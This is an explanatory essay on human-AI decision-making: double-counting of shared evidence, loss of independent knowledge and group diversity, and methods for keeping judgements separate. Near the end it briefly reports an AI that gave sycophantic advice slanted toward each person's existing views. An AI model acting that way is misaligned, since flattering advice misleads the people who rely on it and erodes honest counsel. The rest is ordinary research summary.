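| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.003 | +0.019 |

Each figure is the effect of one source without the other, with a standard error of 0.003 or 0.004. The benefit of the history is largest when the people who set the standard had also read it, and disappears when they had seen only the X-ray. The history can still help with diagnosis, since a persistent cough is evidence about what a shadow is, but scoring against a standard that ignores the history can't give credit for using it. The experiment can't show how much the history improved diagnosis of the actual disease.

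The AI's effect also varies with the standard, from a small benefit to a clear harm, but it is never a large benefit. The AI's lead over the radiologists is less certain. It was more accurate than only 43 to 48 per cent of them, instead of 78 per cent, when the other participants' judgements were used as the standard.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same data more broadly, and its results are slightly more favourable to the AI. It covered all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions and scored each judgement as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 90.09 per cent without the AI to 90.61 per cent with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more. This is only an association, but we would expect it if metaknowledge helps people use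 advice.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019, and newer systems have produced larger gains. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) cites studies in which more comprehensive chest X-ray models improved radiologists' accuracy. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with 83.2 per cent accuracy alone and 91.7 per cent with AI. All eight improved, the junior ones by 12.5 points and the senior ones by 4.4. The finding that AI did not help should therefore not be generalised to current medical AI.

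The newer results don't show that double-counting has stopped, though. A pathologist who counts the evidence on a slide twice can still improve if the model detects enough that she missed.

### When better advice makes people worse

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this contest between new information and double-counting. They prove that, for squared error and some similar measures,

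benefit of the AI = marginal value of its information − behavioural penalty

Here the marginal value is the value of the AI's information to the person. The penalty is the loss from not using that information ideally. For squared error, it is the average squared gap between the person's answer and the ideal one. In the pneumonia example, the marginal value was zero and the penalty was about 0.05, the square of the gap between 89 and 67 per cent, so the doctor would have done better without the advice.

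To see how the two terms change as AI improves, they assume there are many small, equally informative facts about the outcome. The person and the AI each know some of them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the person also knows. If the AI knows ten facts and the person knows six of those, λ is 0.6.

The person in their model neglects correlation completely and has no other fault. She knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are, but she treats all of the AI's facts as new. Let h and a stand for how much the person and the AI know, measured as precision (1 divided by the variance of their errors), and let p be what everyone knows beforehand. Her mean squared error with the AI's advice is

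1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The first term is the error she would have if the two sources were separate, and the second is the error that the overlap adds. Her error without the AI is 1/(p + h), and the AI's error without her is 1/(p + a).

Suppose p and h are both 1, so her own error is 0.500, and the overlap is 60 per cent. Ideal use of a weak AI with a precision of 0.3 would lower her error by 0.013, but the penalty is 0.016, so her error rises slightly. With a precision of 1.1, ideal use would lower her error by 0.064 and the penalty is 0.024. Her error falls to 0.460, which is also better than the AI's own 0.476. With a precision of 1.6, her error falls to 0.426, but the AI's own error is 0.385, so the AI is more accurate without her.

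The pattern depends on the overlap. With p and h still equal to 1, the best arrangement at each level of AI precision is as follows.

| Overlap | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | up to 1.7 | above 1.7 |
| 60% | up to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 80% | up to 1.0 | never | above 1.0 |

When the person already knows less than half of what the AI knows, its advice helps her however weak it is, because the new facts outweigh the repeated ones. When she already knows more than half, a weak AI does harm and only a stronger one helps. When she knows more than 75 per cent in this example, the person and the AI together are never the best choice, however strong the AI is.

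In every row, the AI alone eventually does best. As it learns more, it picks up more of the facts the person already had. She counts each of these shared facts twice, while the AI counts it once, and she has fewer facts left that the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't.

### What the case for automation assumes

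The conclusion depends most on the assumption that people never learn to allow for overlap. In this model, the case for automation comes entirely from people's mistakes. A decision-maker who used the AI's advice ideally would never do worse than the AI alone, whatever the overlap, and would do better if she had information the AI lacked.

Amin and colleagues also assume that overlap stays about the same as AI improves. They justify this by supposing that an AI learns facts at random from a fixed pool. If a hospital's records contain 100 relevant facts and the doctor knows 60 of them, an AI that has learnt 10 will share about 6 with her and an AI that has learnt 50 will share about 30, so the overlap is about 60 per cent of what the AI knows in both cases. Real models don't learn at random, and they may well learn first what doctors have written down most often. Amin and colleagues point out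 that overlap can also change when a model gets access to a new kind of data.

Private information poses a harder problem for the conclusion. The proof shows that the AI should decide alone above some level of precision, but not that an AI can reach that level. If it can never get some of the person's facts, it may run out of facts to learn before it gets there. Suppose the AI has learnt all 100 facts in the records, and the doctor knows 60 of those plus some unrecorded facts she learnt at the bedside. If every fact is equally informative and p is negligible, the formula implies that 11 bedside facts are enough for the doctor with the AI to do better than the AI alone, even though she counts 60 facts twice. More generally, the AI alone can do better in the model than the person it advises only if it has more than half of what she knows. An AI may be able to learn that much of what people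 know about reading an X-ray, but it is much less likely to be able to learn most of what a manager knows after telephoning a former employer.

The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time, and including it would favour automation. Its exact thresholds depend on the assumptions that the evidence is normally distributed, that accuracy is measured by squared error, and that the person trusts the AI fully. The radiologists did not trust it fully, at least on the main estimate.

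*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, examines how trust affects yes-or-no decisions. It shows that trusting an AI too little can partly protect people who double-count, as it did in the pneumonia example. A more capable AI can also make such people less accurate if the overlap is high enough. With full trust, this can happen once the overlap exceeds one half. If people give the AI only 28.5 per cent of the weight they should, the overlap must be about 86 per cent. Encouraging people to trust an AI more could therefore make them less accurate unless they also learn to allow for the evidence they share with it.

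The 28.5 per cent is an estimate from ChatBench, a data set in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Access to a model raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Kong and colleagues calculate that if people had given the advice its proper weight, accuracy would have risen by another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama. The data provide little evidence about double-counting, because the overlap was too small to show how well people allowed for it. Kong and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o alone did better than people using it, whereas Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with either of the same two models did better than both the people alone and the model alone. The result evidently depends on how one scores the conversations, so neither finding is settled.

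Designers can reduce the penalty by changing the AI or by helping people use its advice. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, so that more of its advice is new. A chest X-ray model, for example, would learn from the cases that radiologists got wrong. They also suggest training people, or displaying shared and new evidence separately. Separating the evidence may help, since most people in Enke and Zimmermann's study stopped double-counting once they saw the repetition. But listing the AI's inputs is probably not enough. The radiologists knew that the AI's prediction was based only on the same X-ray, and they still treated it as a separate test.

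Hospital records show that people's behaviour changes with practice, but whether they improve is an open question. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learnt which reports to believe, or just become more willing to agree with the AI.

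## How working with a model can erase what people knew separately

The radiologists came to reject fewer of the clots that the AI reported. If this was only because they had become more willing to agree with it, their hospital was losing some of the knowledge they could have contributed. People who work with a model can lose their separate knowledge in several ways, and the remedy depends on how they lose it.

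### Three kinds of loss

Suppose the manager telephones the former employer and hears about the inherited client, but sets this private information aside and hires the applicant because the model recommends it. A colleague finds that the model's advice usually decides the outcome, so he stops making the calls. Another colleague still makes them, but after a year with the model she has learnt to judge applicants by the same features it uses, and an inherited client no longer seems important to her. Everyone else in the firm who uses the model has changed in the same way.

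All three agree with the model more often than they used to, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them, but initial judgements can, at least partly. If a manager's initial judgement still helps predict outcomes among applicants with the same model inputs, but her final judgement doesn't, she is setting her knowledge aside. If neither does, the firm could switch the model off for a random sample of applicants and see whether any of her knowledge returns.

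| What has happened | What the firm would find with the model switched off |
|---|---|
| She sets her information aside | Her decisions reflect it again immediately |
| She has stopped gathering it | Her decisions reflect it only once she resumes her calls, or if somebody gives her notes of a call |
| She has come to judge as the model does | Her decisions don't reflect it even when she has the notes, and her mistakes resemble her colleagues' |

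The firm would also need some managers who had never used the model for comparison, because former employers might simply have become less forthcoming. Most existing evidence comes from much simpler experiments.

### Naming dogs with an AI's help

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied how AI advice affects unique human knowledge. They combined a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. The task was to classify images, for example by naming a dog's breed, according to *Artificial Intelligence Made Me Write this…*, Red Sky Alliance's account of the research.

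The same team had used this kind of task in an earlier paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), in which people recruited online classified 100 photographs. They chose from ten possible answers for each photograph, and each answer was illustrated with 13 example pictures. On average, people working alone classified 72 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the AI classified 77 per cent correctly.

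The people could still correct many of the AI's mistakes. When the researchers used a person's unaided answers for the photographs the AI was unsure about, and the AI's answers for the rest, each pair was right 87 per cent of the time on average. If the people had seen the AI's answers first and always copied them, the pairs would only have matched the AI's own 77 per cent.

In the 2021 study, AI advice made people more accurate individually, but their choices became more alike and their unique human knowledge declined. The researchers then used the experimental data to simulate the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined answers to be better than a typical person's. In the simulation, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. The Borgs in the paper's title are the cyborgs from *Star Trek*, who perform well but have no individuality.

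The person and the AI look at the same photograph, so this unique knowledge is mostly skill rather than private information. Private information, such as what a manager learns from a telephone call, could be lost in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how readily she would give it up. A decline in unique knowledge also doesn't mean that people have forgotten anything. Someone who changes a correct "husky" to the AI's incorrect "malamute" may still recognise the next husky without the AI. Red Sky Alliance quotes Alok Gupta, one of the researchers, as saying that people "start mimicking AI and stop taxing their own brains". The results are consistent with mimicking, but only a later test without the AI could show a lasting loss of ability.

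### Why better individuals can make a worse group

Suppose Farid, Grace and Hugo each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the group's answer is whatever at least two of them say. Without a model, each person gets different questions wrong, so the group gets all ten right. If they all copy a model that is wrong only about questions 1 and 2, the group gets those two wrong.

| | Wrong without the model | Wrong with the model |
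|---|---|---|
| Farid | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Grace | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Hugo | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Majority | none | 1, 2 |

Each person's score rises from seven to eight, but the group's score falls from ten to eight. Grace and Hugo used to outvote Farid on the first two questions, but now nobody corrects the model.

Real people's mistakes never fit together this neatly. Suppose instead that each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and all their errors are unrelated. Each person uses the model's answer in a random share of cases and their own judgement in the rest.

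| Share of cases in which people take the model's answer | Each person's accuracy | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Half | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When people take half of the model's answers, the group of five loses little, but the group of eleven loses most of its advantage over the model. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states that majority voting works well when people are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Advice from a good model helps people be right more often, but it can also make their errors more correlated.

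The same trade-off applies when a group averages numerical forecasts. If n people each have a mean squared error of v, the mean squared error of their average is

v/n + (1 − 1/n) × c

Here c is the average product of two people's errors, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose ten planners each have an error of 100, and c is 20. Their average has an error of 10 + 18 = 28. If a shared model lowers each planner's error to 60 but raises c to 50, the error of the average rises to 6 + 45 = 51, so the firm's combined forecast is much worse even though every planner has improved.

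A model doesn't always make people's errors more alike, though. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a cancer diagnosis experiment in which people without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time and their majority vote was right 70.5 per cent of the time. The vote would have reached 75.6 per cent if their errors had been independent, so the participants already shared many mistakes. AI help during the task made individuals more accurate, cut a measure of their common errors from 47.1 to 25.7, and increased the gain from voting. One likely explanation is that the AI didn't share the participants' habits and that they accepted its corrections on different cases. Convergence is therefore a greater danger to a group whose members know different things than to one whose members make the same mistakes.

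### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

People may also converge on questions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with an AI coding agent, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it.

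On the way, the analysts had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' levels of output or compare how they changed over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally

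Each choice had two defensible options. A coin toss, made separately for each analyst and each choice, decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its side had been assigned.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that experts went with the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time. In 39 per cent of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

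A fifth coin toss set the agent's view on the final recommendation. Its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the sides the agent took on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's conclusion and still reach one that depended on its earlier advice.

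This is strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts' judgement, but not that they lost information. The cooperative was fictional, so the analysts had no private information about it, and they could switch from one defensible option to another without giving up anything true. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, which may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary assistant.

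The coin tosses kept the analysts from converging because they pushed different people in different directions. An agent at work is not assigned a side. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without one, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Suppose many analysts use an agent that always favours the same options, and each follows it 86 per cent of the time. Any two of them would then match on all four choices about a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if they chose at random. A cooperative that commissioned two reports could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

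Asking the analysts would have revealed little of the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A firm therefore can't rely on its managers' own accounts to find out whether they still judge independently.

According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Few employers would give up these gains for a wider range of defensible choices.

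### Right answers that people gave up

People who follow wrong advice can give up something they know. Marcoccia and colleagues created this situation in their experiments by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With no money at stake, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 17 to 44 per cent of questions, depending on the experiment, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for people with AI.

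People who used AI gave fewer right answers, as well as replacing blanks with wrong ones. The share of right answers was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Since the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, the advice must have reduced the share of right answers by about two thirds.

Some may have remembered the uniform and then deferred to the AI, while others may never have tried to remember it. The experiments can't tell these cases apart, because nobody recorded an answer before the advice appeared. But the knowledge had not disappeared. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With AI advice, these payments raised the share of right answers from 7 to 14 per cent. Without AI advice, the share was 27 per cent with or without the payments. The advice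 was no better when money was at stake, so people must have been more willing to rely on themselves.

They still answered far too often. Under those payments, people without AI would have lost about 4 cents on average over the six questions and people with AI about 39 cents, whereas anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

When people stop saying "I don't know", an organisation also loses a cue to consult someone else. If a hospital refers a case to a specialist only when the first physician admits to being unsure, it will refer fewer cases when physicians adopt the model's confidence. However, the experiments do not show whether people stop admitting doubt to the same degree when the advice is usually right. In that case, they would often have less reason to doubt.

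### Whether people keep looking

The participants could have looked the films up, but the researchers didn't record whether they did. Studying whether people stop gathering information is harder than studying whether they ignore information they have, because you can't tell from the manager's judgement that a call was never made.

Stopping the calls can be sensible, because a call that can't change the decision is worth nothing. A manager who understood this would make fewer calls about strong applicants and keep calling about borderline ones. If the firm's phone records showed that she had cut both equally, she would probably be skipping some calls that could change her decision.

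*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) treats gathering information as a choice that depends on the AI's advice, whereas in the model by Amin and colleagues a person knows the same amount with or without an AI. If advice leads people to find out less, a firm that assumes their knowledge is fixed will overestimate what they and the AI can achieve together.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) found that physicians evaluating a system's advice sometimes relied on their beliefs instead of the data, or searched for information too superficially. This suggests that physicians can search poorly when they have advice, but comparing what the same physicians look up with and without the system would be more convincing.

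In a longer trial, André Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, according to an account published by Imperial College London. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent. The students were learning material that anyone could look up, so the trial provides little evidence about private information. But it suggests that using AI can leave people with less knowledge of their own weeks later, which an experiment lasting an hour can't detect.

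If a firm's managers stop telephoning former employers, the harm may also come late. Without those calls, nobody will notice that salespeople with inherited clients tend to disappoint, and the firm will have no records from which a future model could learn this.

### When it is right to follow

If the model knows more than the person, following it is usually right. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

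Convergence on the right answer doesn't make a decision worse either. In the example with eleven people, the majority was right 92 per cent of the time without the model. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, the group would do better by copying it. The loss comes entirely from cases where the model is wrong and the group would have been right, and these become rarer as models improve.

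People may also converge because they have learnt something. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI was sycophantic, slanting its advice towards what each person already thought. Choices converged most on tasks where the AI gave relatively more opposing arguments, as one would expect if the advice contained useful information. Convergence alone is therefore a poor sign that knowledge has been lost.

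Variety matters more when the aim is to find new ideas. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of toy design in which 6 per cent of the ideas generated with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people working without it. It also reports that scientists who adopt AI publish 67 per cent more papers, but that AI research covers a range of topics that is about 5 per cent narrower. The scientists may have chosen AI because they already worked on subjects with plenty of data, so AI may not have caused all of the narrowing.

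Shared errors can also do harm when decisions are not made by vote. Suppose a good applicant applies to three firms, each of which wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good applicants. If the firms' errors are unrelated, the applicant has a less than 3 per cent chance of being rejected by all three. If the firms all adopt the same model, which wrongly rejects only 20 per cent, each firm makes fewer mistakes, but the applicant's chance of being rejected by all three rises to 20 per cent.

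### Keeping separate judgements

An organisation can use a model without first showing everyone its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the person's and the AI's judgements independently and then combining them. In a hybrid confirmation tree, for example, an answer is accepted if a person and the AI independently agree on it. If they disagree, a second person is asked and the majority answer is used. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, this method is right 83 per cent of the time and needs the second person in only 38 per cent of cases.

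Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage for mixed groups. Adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians, or one person to a group of AI models, substantially improved the group's diagnoses, because people and AI made different errors. All the cases were written, so the study didn't test what a physician might learn by examining the patient.

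Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the AI's advice instead, and found that this worked well for both individuals and groups. A hospital might show each physician the model's advice only on the kinds of cases that physician tends to get wrong. The physicians would improve without all copying the same answers.

These methods protect differences in skill better than they protect a fact that only one person knows. If only one of eleven managers has phoned the former employer and learned about the inherited client, the other ten can outvote her even if everyone judged independently. Her colleagues need to hear about the client before they vote.
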